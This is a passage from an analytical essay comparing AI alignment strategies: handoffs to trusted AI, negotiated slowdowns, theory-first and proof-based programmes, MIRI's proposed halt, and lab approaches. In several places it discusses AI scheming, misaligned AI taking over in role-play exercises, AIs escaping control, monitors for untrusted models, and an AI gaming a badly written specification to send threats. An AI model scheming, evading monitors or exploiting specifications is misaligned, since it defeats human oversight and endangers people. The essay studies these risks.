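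The authors would depart from the rule in several cases. They would consider pausing sooner if their safeguards would fail before Min-H, though in Plan C they would probably accept some risk of losing control early to leave time for the handoff. A company with an unusually long lead could pause twice. Bad security could also mean that a company loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early. If Chinese developers were advancing mainly by stealing an American company's models and algorithms, they would slow down when the company did, and it might do best to go no faster than the Chinese developers could on their own.

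The company might go beyond Min-H before the handoff if it could safely contain more capable AI and people could keep up with the results, or if it had a method it was confident would prevent scheming at the higher level. It might also want the extra capability to pursue an alternative to the handoff, such as whole brain emulation. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that emulation would take three to five years of enormous effort even with powerful AI to help, which makes it almost hopeless in Plan C. A safety team at a reckless company may have no say in whether the company goes beyond Min-H, and it might have to wait for more capable models to help it finish even basic preparations.

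The authors think companies probably won't do any of this deliberately. They expect companies to push capabilities past Min-H too quickly, and also to hand over too late because keeping people in charge sounds safer. In practice, the AI would gradually take over as people lost the ability to follow events. A planned handoff would at least require someone to decide that the AI was ready.

There may also be no safe capability level at which to pause. Safety strategy involves problems with very little data, so an AI may need to match the best human experts at learning from a few examples. But an AI that learned so efficiently could train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that a handoff doesn't require this ability, but he isn't confident, and says this concern makes the whole approach look less attractive.

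### The Basin of Good Deference

The AI doesn't have to be perfect at the handoff if it is good enough to build better successors. Greenblatt says an AI is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems it builds are better in all three respects, without causing a catastrophe on the way. If the AI starts just outside this basin, each generation of systems could be worse than the last.

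Suppose each generation of AI passes on 80 per cent of its flaws to the next. After ten generations, about 11 per cent of the original flaws remain. If each generation instead has 120 per cent as many flaws as the one before, there are about six times as many after ten. Two companies might therefore start with AI that looked equally good, and one might end up with far more flawed AI than the other.

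The idea extends an older one, that an AI which sincerely accepts correction will help people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt asks for more than corrigibility because a well-meaning AI could still approve a dangerous successor through bad judgement, or fall behind a competitor's AI by being too cautious. His target is an AI comparable to the best human experts in safety research and strategy, and about as trustworthy as a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers". It would have to stay that way through the equivalent of decades of work.

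Greenblatt is "pretty confident" that something like the basin is real, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to get into. If there is no such basin, people could still let AI do other work, but they couldn't rely on it to keep later generations of AI safe, and would need a different end state.

To find out whether an AI was ready, the company would first have to rule out scheming. It would then test the AI on problems whose answers people know but the AI doesn't, such as rediscovering unpublished research, and train it to do better without merely teaching it the tests. Redwood Research's essay mostly covers the later steps and assumes that scheming has been handled separately, though Greenblatt says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. He expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if the company has only a few months for it, and much easier with a few years.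 Kokotajlo also thinks a few months probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment, even with expert AI help. This lack of time is the main reason they both prefer Plan A.

### Could people verify the deal?

A slowdown that the two countries can't verify would give each a reason to cheat, and much of the monitoring technology doesn't yet exist at scale. Kokotajlo replies that the deal could begin without it, at a higher cost. He and his co-authors estimate that the equipment would eventually add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. He wants companies to publish their research logs continuously because inspectors who visited monthly could miss a lot, or mistake dangerous work for harmless alignment research. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough.

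Publishing everything has dangers too. One reader pointed out that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Another noted that publication can't be undone, which conflicts with the plan's aim of being reversible. Kokotajlo himself thinks full transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

Regulators could also know what a company is doing without knowing whether it is safe. The authors' greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will examine a dangerous system and approve it. Transparency would let rival companies and independent scientists argue against the approval, and a slower pace would give regulators time to learn. But regulators would still need to assess overall safety, and the deal doesn't include a method for doing that well.

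Other critics worry that inspectors might miss a secret data centre that a government had filled with smuggled chips. The authors give the example of one under a hydroelectric power station. They calculate that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had before the deal, and they estimate a roughly 10 per cent chance that it would secretly develop AI at the level of top human experts before 2040. A reader asked what would happen if the project discovered a more brain-like design that needed far less compute. One of the authors answered that such breakthroughs have been rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success.

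Kokotajlo's more general reply is that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in months, so anyone who fears the secret project should fear having no deal even more. That is a good argument for making some deal, but it doesn't show that this one would hold.

One critic thought the greater danger was in the legal data centres. He argued that millions of AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape any political control, however closely people watched them. Plan A relies on those systems being containable, as does the recommendation to pause at Min-H, but under Plan A the containment would have to last for years.

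### Would governments agree, and keep to it?

The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought they had assumed too much about politicians, most of whom don't regard AI and China as one problem. A president who feared the AI companies might simply take them over, which would be easier to explain to voters. Others doubt that any deal could satisfy both countries, since China might not accept permanent second place and the United States might not give up first. Alexander replies that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind. But the tie would be incomplete, because the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout Plan A.

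Kokotajlo has changed his mind about how to begin. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. This would show that the United States was serious, and it would improve safety somewhat even if the talks took longer than expected.

The group has also run about ten role-playing exercises in which the two countries have agreed in principle to a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average than its usual exercises, which begin with a race, but some still ended badly. In one, governments restricted compute without making research transparent, and learned little about alignment in several years. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises offer some evidence about which kinds of deal are fragile, but none that countries would make one, because the players start from an agreement.

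Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues that a failed deal could be worse than no deal. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed they could have ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, and an intelligence explosion would be correspondingly faster. The plan is to destroy the new hardware if that happens. Each country's chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. Or each country could build its new data centres near its rival, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in one such as Canada, so that the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. Davidson doubts that governments would carry this out, because by then their economies would depend on those chips, and a country that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in return.

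He would rather limit new hardware and let algorithms improve, because data centres would take a long time to build if a deal collapsed. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative". He still prefers the original plan because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because new kinds of AI are more likely than larger numbers of familiar ones to defeat existing safety methods. Plentiful compute would also let companies use safer designs that are less efficient.

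This dispute seems to matter a great deal, because the authors think the deal has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent. If both estimates are right, at most 30 per cent of collapsed or weakened deals would end in catastrophe. Yet he also thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not in a race like the present one. These estimates are consistent only if many weakened deals would still prevent a race, or if lessons from the slowdown would make the next race much safer.

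### Would the AI be wise enough?

Both plans end with people trusting AI on questions whose answers they can't check. A commenter on *AI 2040* pointed to its rules for settling space, which forbid torture and slavery. Applying them to new kinds of minds would require working out what counts as suffering, and *AI 2040* leaves much of that to superintelligence. One author replied that AI might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, but agreed that this might be very difficult to achieve and might not happen by default. He called it a big concern and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

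The same weakness could ruin a handoff much earlier, when the AI has to decide whether a successor is safe. Greenblatt mostly rejects the objection that human experts disagree too deeply about alignment for anyone to recognize good judgement. He names four people with very different views, including Kokotajlo and Nate Soares of MIRI, and thinks AI with judgement as good as any one of theirs would probably be good enough. Bad choices within that range might make the work several times slower, but he doesn't expect them to be fatal. He also hopes to test on AIs which ways of reasoning lead to accurate predictions, which is hard to do with people.

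Under Plan A, many people would have years to work with roughly human-level AI and find out how good its judgement was, whereas a single company would have a few months to do this under Plan C.

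## The plans that put theory or a halt first

Bootstrapping and the planned handoff both rely on AI to do most of the alignment research. Some researchers expect that any AI able to solve alignment would also be clever enough to be dangerous, so somebody would have to align it first. They want superintelligence delayed until it can be made safe without trusting AI to do the research. Some of them would rely on a better theory of goals and agents, and others on mathematical proof. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, during which humans with enhanced intelligence would do the research.

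### Soares's case against most agendas

Nate Soares of MIRI made the main argument for waiting in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI quickly becomes capable in many new fields and its good behaviour does not carry over as well as its abilities.

His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and for a long time drives such as hunger helped people do that well enough. Then humans developed culture and science, became far more capable, and invented birth control. Much of the new ability came from culture rather than genes, so selection had little chance to correct people's goals. An AI might likewise gain much of its ability from its own thinking and learning. If so, its developers couldn't count on alignment improving with each gain in capability.

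Soares tests agendas against the deliberately silly task of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular lattice, and the AI doesn't have to accept correction, but he thinks nobody knows how to build it. Developers could train an AI to make diamonds in many different settings, but he expects it to pursue something else after the sharp left turn. Making an AI reliably truthful requires solving the same problem for a target that is much harder to define.

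He then discussed other people's plans through imaginary conversations with them, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of those people. One plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares thought the second system would probably stop understanding the first just as the first began to invent its own concepts. If it did keep up, developers would have two dangerously capable systems to keep honest. He endorsed work on tools for reading the internal activity of neural networks, but thought it would solve the hard part only if it succeeded wildly. The tools would have to work on the AI's new concepts, the AI would have to be a kind that people could aim at a chosen goal, and people would have to understand it well enough to do so.

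Several of the people Soares criticized replied. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that the plans he favoured didn't engage much with the sharp left turn, and said this was because he thought it unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent and objected to his confidence more than to his worry. A researcher on the plan with the second system said the plan was meant to solve a different part of the problem. Another reader rejected the analogy with evolution, arguing that training an AI may be more like the way people acquire their goals, which is by learning, using the learning process and reward circuits that evolution shaped.

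Paul Christiano disagreed with Soares about how to do research. He prefers to find and work on the hardest difficulties that people can describe concretely. He would accept the sharp left turn as the common obstacle if he had looked at many plausible approaches and seen them all fail because of it, but he hadn't. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that describing the problem faithfully may itself be the hard part, in which case Christiano's method fails automatically. A third reader warned instead that someone could spend forever trying to describe a difficulty that doesn't exist.

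Soares doesn't show that a sharp left turn will happen. AI has improved since 2022 through a long series of models rather than in one leap, which is some evidence against him, though he was describing AI more capable than any that existed then. His argument is strongest against bootstrapping, because each handover relies on evidence from one generation applying to the next. If a sharp left turn came between two generations, that evidence could be worthless, and people might not know.

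### Theory first

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2021) proposed to sort out the field's basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. The last two of his four steps were a joke, but he seriously put the plan's chance of success at better than even.

He compared working directly on alignment to improving gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. Trial and error helps only if people can recognize progress, and he thought they couldn't yet. People didn't know whether a bacterium is an agent, what kind of mathematical object human values are, or how to work out what goal a trained network has learned. Engineers who launch satellites know which approximations they can make. Alignment researchers can make up answers to such questions, but the answers may apply only to the networks they happen to have.

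Wentworth started with abstraction, the way a mind summarizes a complicated world in simpler concepts. For example, the molecules of a gas in a box collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their positions and speeds soon grows until almost all the detail is useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. Their usefulness is a fact about the gas, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence should all find the same summary. If many human concepts are natural in this sense, an AI with a very different mind may still have them, and researchers may be able to find them inside it.

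He and his colleagues made this precise with what they call natural latents. Take two parts of a system, *X* and *Y*, and a summary *S*. The summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Redundancy.** Someone could work out *S* from *X* alone or from *Y* alone.
- **Mediation.** Once *S* is known, *X* gives no further information about *Y*, so that P(*X*, *Y* | *S*) = P(*X* | *S*) × P(*Y* | *S*).

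The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end of the box, and someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the molecules at one end by examining those at the other. When both conditions hold, *S* contains all the information that the two parts share.

The second half of the plan has changed. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth aims to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, find one that would make a good goal, and "Retarget the Search", which means pointing the AI's problem-solving ability at that concept. Soares doubted that this would work but welcomed it as an attempt to solve the real problem, because it might let people identify an AI's concepts even after its way of thinking had changed.

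Readers of the update raised two objections to the idea that the important concepts are natural. One thought that love, humour and the way people's values would change as they grew wiser might all depend on having a human mind, so an AI might have no use for such concepts. Another suggested that technical diagrams may look so alike because they show what human minds can handle, whereas Wentworth hopes to explain the similarity by the structure of the world. Methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C because of a huge number of interacting details, and no textbook has a diagram of them because no human could follow it. An AI with a larger working memory might divide the world into different concepts.

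Wentworth's timetable is a bigger problem. In 2021 he expected the field to have a workable set of questions and tools in about five years, which is roughly now. In his 2025 update he described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold so far, and said that he and his colleagues "don't know yet" what the next one will look like. He had also written that when AI was 18 to 24 months from becoming dangerous, he would switch to putting together the best alignment method he could from what he understood by then. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed (2026) in a June interview that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. If Irving is right, Wentworth is reaching that point. But Wentworth now plans to keep working on the theory until very late. He would give some of the work to AI, but thinks progress would still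 depend on whether humans understood enough to tell good research from plausible rubbish.

A shortage of researchers may explain some of the delay. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject. The same survey's page on theory lists only 65 papers across nine agendas.

Wentworth knew of one easier route with no obvious fatal flaw: simulating humans working on alignment for a very long time. He didn't pursue it because he expected AI to become dangerous before it could imitate people accurately enough. Orthogonal, whose researchers plan by backchaining, hopes to write a similar idea into an AI's goal. Its best candidate, QACI, would define good actions by what a person would have concluded if someone had given them a different question to think about at some moment in the past. The AI would estimate that conclusion as well as it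 could without perfectly simulating the person, much as a mathematician can estimate a quantity without calculating it exactly.

Orthogonal wants an AI's goal to consist entirely of mathematics because the AI's concepts may change as it learns. A goal that refers to the AI's concept of happiness could then change meaning, whereas a formula would not. Orthogonal's researchers would first write a formula that an AI with unlimited computing power could safely pursue, then design a real AI that pursues it well enough. They see little hope of giving such a goal to current systems, which weren't built to pursue one, but they would use those systems as components or research tools.

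Orthogonal's founders don't expect to succeed in more than half of possible futures, "or maybe even >10%". They defend the work as a way to make more futures turn out well. To save the world, the AI would also have to leave human control and improve itself enormously, so people couldn't correct a mistake in the formula. Many plans in this family accept a low chance of success in order to address the case in which alignment is very hard. Carlsmith finds it disturbing that many of the alternatives seem to have no answer for that case except to die.

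### Guarantees first

Another group of researchers would accept work from an AI they don't trust, as long as it came with a proof. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI. The programmer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, turned it into a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

Suppose an AI designs a controller for the gates of a reservoir. The approach needs three things:

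1. **A world model** describes mathematically how rain, rivers and the gates change the water level. It has to represent uncertainty, including cases where nobody can give reliable probabilities.
2. **A specification** states which results are acceptable. Here it might require that the chance of water ever going over the dam is at most one in a million.
3. **A verifier** checks a proof that the controller meets the specification in every situation the model allows.

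The AI can supply the proof as a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Here it could be a formula that gives every possible state of the reservoir a danger score. The score must never be negative, must start at one in a million or less, and must be at least 1 whenever water goes over the dam. If the verifier also confirms that the controller never lets the expected score rise from one moment to the next, the chance of an overflow is at most one in a million. This bound doesn't depend on how the AI found the formula or on whether the AI meant well.

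The verifier is the easiest of these to trust, because it can be a small program that experts have examined closely. The world model is much harder to trust. If it leaves out the possibility of a landslide into the reservoir, the dam can overflow even if the proof is flawless. Engineers understand reservoirs well, but a superintelligence would act on people, markets and governments, and might use technology that nobody had thought to model. The specification would also have to define which effects on people, markets and governments were harmful. Safeguarded AI aimed to show that the method works in narrower domains, such as electricity grids and supply chains, in the hope that this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its work.

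The programme originally planned to pay a team to develop AI that was good at these tasks. But in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the leading companies' models were improving so fast that they would probably learn to do these tasks anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than at the start, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the plan and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also replaced a planned round of projects on physical systems with work on cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available.

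Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and davidad advises it. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Its eight cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used in millions of Android devices. There is good reason to think such work can succeed, because formally verified software in an earlier American project withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But the programme no longer has a route to its original goal, a world in which powerful AI everywhere would have to prove that its actions were safe. It now provides tools for other plans, including those that need to contain an untrusted AI.

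Carlsmith warns that people who concentrate on provable safety may neglect less ambitious methods that would help more. The revised programme is less open to that criticism than the original, because secure software is useful under any plan.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2026 AI systems proved a series of famous mathematical conjectures, and computers checked many of the proofs. Guarantees once looked impractical partly because formal verification took so much expert labour that people could apply it only to small programs. AI can now do much of that work, and a proof checker gives it unusually clear feedback. As davidad points out, an AI can write incorrect code that passes a set of tests, but to satisfy a proof checker it must show that the code works in every case.

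An AI can still exploit a badly written specification. Suppose a company asks for proof that an AI will never send a harmful message, and defines a harmful message as one that contains a phrase on a banned list. The AI could give a valid proof of this and still send threats that avoid those phrases. Ammann writes that as proving becomes easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to examine those most carefully.

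Mathematicians stated the famous conjectures clearly enough that everyone agreed on what they meant, so a proof settled them. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned. Answering most of Wentworth's questions means finding definitions. If someone found the right definition of an agent, AI might prove the important theorems about agents within days, but a proof can't show that the definition is right.

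Quick proofs could still help people choose between definitions. A researcher who proposed a definition of corrigibility could ask an AI to prove that a corrigible system never resists being switched off, or to find a counterexample. If the AI found one, the researcher could discard the definition immediately instead of spending years defending it. Ammann's programme calls for tools of this kind, which would reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases. They would be good at eliminating bad definitions, but several definitions might survive, or one might survive only because nobody asked about the case in which it fails. People would also need more time to think than they are likely to have in a race.

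### A halt, then smarter humans

MIRI worked on the theory of alignment for many years and now says on its website that the problem "is not on track to be solved" before companies build superhuman AI. In 2023 it changed its strategy, and according to MIRI (2024) its first objective became an international agreement to stop progress towards such AI. A footnote in the same update says that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky don't think humanity should attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. They would enhance people first and let the enhanced people do it. MIRI's route therefore has four steps:

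1. Governments build the legal and technical means to restrict AI development, which MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls an "Off Switch".
2. They use it to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere.
3. During the halt, scientists find ways to make some people much more intelligent.
4. Those people work out how to align a superintelligence, and only then does anyone build one.

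*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 calculations, fewer than developers used for some freely downloadable models in 2025. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI. The negotiated slowdown in *Plan A* would let AI improve up to the level of human experts, but this agreement would stop it well before then.

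The coalition would also ban research into better ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues regret this but think a limit on computing power would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and people could then build it without anyone's approval. After ten years it would take about 60,000 times fewer. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. A single invention could also cut years off the time the limit stays effective. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make the ban easier to enforce.

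The halt could last for decades. It would end when certain conditions were met, such as alignment researchers having a years-long record of solving problems and agreeing that they had a method that would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that AI might do the research sooner if companies were much more careful than they are. But the first AI systems able to help might not be clever enough to solve the problem quickly, and cleverer ones would be more dangerous to build.

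Yudkowsky and Soares explain their preference for enhanced humans in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists who were wrongly sure they were close to turning lead into gold. People usually discover such mistakes by trying and failing, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence could kill everyone. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and people one or two steps beyond him might learn to notice their own self-deception, until they expected an idea to work only when it would. They would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, so others could judge their character in the usual ways.

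Carlsmith's argument for starting with automated researchers applies here too. Someone who thinks AI as good as human experts couldn't solve alignment must explain why enhanced humans could. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that enhanced humans would be better than any expert alive and much easier to trust than AI of the same ability. This answer is reasonable, but nobody has yet made such a person. The research repository on the book's website lists methods including selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adult brains, and connecting brains to computers. The website doesn't claim that any of this would be "easy or guaranteed". Children born from edited embryos would need two decades or more before they could do research, and methods for adults are more speculative. Enhanced people might also use their abilities to build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that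 enhancement would reduce the danger overall, but leaves the reasons it might increase the danger for later instalments.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement would be useless in a race. They say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that people who dislike it can still support the halt. But supporters of a halt need some account of what the halt is for. Without one, they would have to keep it forever or lift it with the problem unsolved.

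### Whether a halt could come in time

A halt has to include almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Neither delay is nearly long enough to enhance a generation of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a global agreement doesn't exist, so they propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

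Interest in a ban has grown since they wrote. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and Britain. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent American ban and a new government department to enforce it (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Unlike MIRI's plan, a permanent ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence for good. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for the ability to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

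China and the United States have begun to discuss AI safety, but not a halt. After the two presidents met in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". A few days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the warning didn't include a call to slow down, and that China's record of the meeting gives little detail.

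Delay would also make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues thought their draft would be technically sufficient if adopted at once, because governments could concentrate on preventing new training. Once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, people could use it to find the improvements that the agreement bans. The employees' letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If governments halt training only after that has happened, they will have to control how people use existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections than those in the draft.

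## The case for working forward without a fixed end state

All the plans described so far start from a chosen end state and work backward. Some researchers think nobody knows enough about superintelligence to do this well. They would start with existing AI systems and the ways they fail, then improve the safeguards as the systems become more capable.

### Google DeepMind's reliance on gradual progress

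Google DeepMind works this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) covers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. The lab works on safeguards now when it can foresee how a dangerous capability would arise. Otherwise it waits for more evidence, because a safeguard is much easier to design once people understand the capability.

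Shah and colleagues think AI this powerful could plausibly exist by 2030, so they want "anytime" safeguards, which a developer could put in place quickly whenever needed. That favours methods that fit into how companies already train their models. More theoretical approaches might give stronger guarantees, but may not be ready in time. Shah and colleagues still consider agent foundations, the kind of theory Wentworth works on, worth funding as a longer-term bet outside their main approach.

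The developers' first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the goals they intended. They would supervise it partly through scalable oversight, such as debates between two copies of the model. The second line is to limit the damage if that training fails. They treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, restricting its access and using a cheap monitor to check its actions and pass suspicious cases to a more expensive one.

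It is safe to put off work on some risks only if dangerous capabilities don't appear without warning. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They can tolerate an occasional jump if it is confined to a narrow skill and doesn't take a model from useless to reliable in one step. They have some good evidence for this assumption. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. Performance on single tasks is less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few on which a model leapt from guessing to more than 90 per cent. Two of these leaps, by GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and by GPT-4 on a test of reasoning about past bets, came with a roughly tenfold or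 greater increase in training compute.

Progress can be smooth in this sense and still be abrupt for people living through it. Suppose every tenfold increase in research effort brings the same improvement. Human researchers take five years to achieve one such increase, and automated researchers then achieve the next in three months. People have three months, instead of five years, to respond to an improvement of the same size.

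Whether this could happen without extra hardware depends partly on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. If AI did all the research and *r* were above 1, each doubling would come sooner than the last. For computer chess, which has the best data, one estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues conclude that they should be ready for runaway growth, and would have AI do more of the safety research to keep up. They see automation as a way to speed up the work, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team made an automated researcher its main goal.

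### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason for not planning around one future, which is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. It describes three possibilities:

- **Optimistic.** Existing methods, such as training a model on human feedback, are already largely sufficient. Anthropic's safety research would then matter less, and the company might turn to misuse and the effects of AI on jobs and international power.
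- **Intermediate.** AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expects its research to make the most difference here.
- **Pessimistic.** People cannot control AI that is much more capable than they are. Anthropic would try to prove this and persuade the world's institutions to prevent anyone from building it.

Anthropic wants research that is useful in all three scenarios, so it works both on making AI safer and on measuring how safe it is. If the safety methods keep failing, that is evidence for the pessimistic scenario, and good measurements would help convince other people of it. The company treats its research plans as short-term bets and says that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". It thinks people who reason about advanced AI without experiments may fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

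But Anthropic also warns that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. In that case, experiments on weaker models would go well in both scenarios, so good results wouldn't help show which one is true. Anthropic proposes acting as though the pessimistic scenario may be true until there is enough evidence against it. That rule is sensible, but forward-looking experiments may never provide that evidence.

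### The stepping-stones argument

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue more generally against aiming at ambitious goals. They think the steps that lead to such a goal rarely resemble it, so people who judge each step by how close it seems to the goal will reject steps they need. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a review of their book, gives the example of someone trying to build a computer a thousand years ago, who probably wouldn't have started with vacuum tubes, although these were an important step towards the first computers.

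Their evidence comes from programs that imitate evolution by making random changes to many candidate solutions and choosing which to keep. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested two such programs on simulated robots in a maze. One kept the robots that finished nearest the exit, which can trap the search in a dead end close to it. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and kept robots that finished somewhere new. In a difficult maze, novelty search found the way out in 39 of 40 attempts, and the first program did so in 3. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked an average of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for robots from a program that selected for walking.

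A second experiment used Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. Its users produced a recognizable skull in 74 generations. The skull's ancestors had looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people had chosen them for their own sake. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then gave the same software the skull as a target and had it keep the pictures that most resembled the skull. In 20 runs of 30,000 generations each, with ten times as many pictures per generation as on the website, the software never produced the skull.

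If alignment is like this, the decisive discovery may come from work that doesn't look like a step towards safe superintelligence. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, made a similar point by asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Other readers replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that scientists following their curiosity had helped create dangerous AI.

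The experiments are weaker evidence against backcasting than they seem. They tested programs that reward resemblance to a goal, but a backcaster asks what has to exist just before the goal, which may look different. The planners in Denmark's Region of Zealand found by working backward that they needed to save energy, which doesn't look like generating renewable power. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) also limits its argument to ambitious objectives and accepts that modest ones work well. Tracing computer chips for a treaty is much closer to a modest objective than aligning a superintelligence.

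Exploration has trouble reaching particular goals too. Nobody needed Picbreeder to produce a skull, and users who want a specific picture usually fail to get it. When Lehman and Stanley tried 360 randomly generated mazes, novelty search did best, but no method tested could reliably solve many of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 squares. Safety researchers need a particular result, possibly within a few years, and other interesting discoveries would not make up for missing it.

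The argument is strongest where planners can't name the steps in advance. Lehman and Stanley point out that programmers can sometimes guide evolution through a series of easier goals, but for ambitious problems it may be impossible to choose the right series beforehand. The Danish planners already understood how energy systems work, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how to align a superintelligence.

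### Whether the field has the concepts to plan with

Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science, used "paradigm" to mean the methods, values and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Some alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic" because they think it lacks one. For example, Wentworth complains that people don't know what sort of mathematical object human values are. If he is right, two people could agree on the milestone "confirm that the AI has the right goals" and mean different things by it, so a plan made of such milestones would be much less precise than it looked.

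One alignment researcher outside effective altruism, the movement that has funded much of this work, replied that the claim is parochial, having seen it almost exclusively on a few of the movement's forums and in its courses. The researcher argued that many people choose an existing framework and use it to design a safety mechanism, but readers of those forums rarely pay much attention to the results. Funders who prefer pre-paradigmatic research also give researchers a reason never to move beyond it. And anyone who rejects every existing framework can avoid both reading other people's work and thinking about the policies that might follow from it.

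These incentives may explain why the claim is popular, but they don't show that it is false. Having several frameworks helps little if people can't agree which one will apply to superintelligence. Another reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* quoted Kuhn's view that a paradigm gains its status by solving problems that practitioners consider acute. That seems a fairer test than counting frameworks or forums.

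A shortage of concepts doesn't settle whether to plan forward or backward. Wentworth plans backward anyway, with better concepts as his first milestone. People who work forward also need concepts to decide what counts as a failure and whether they have fixed it.

### What backcasters can say in reply

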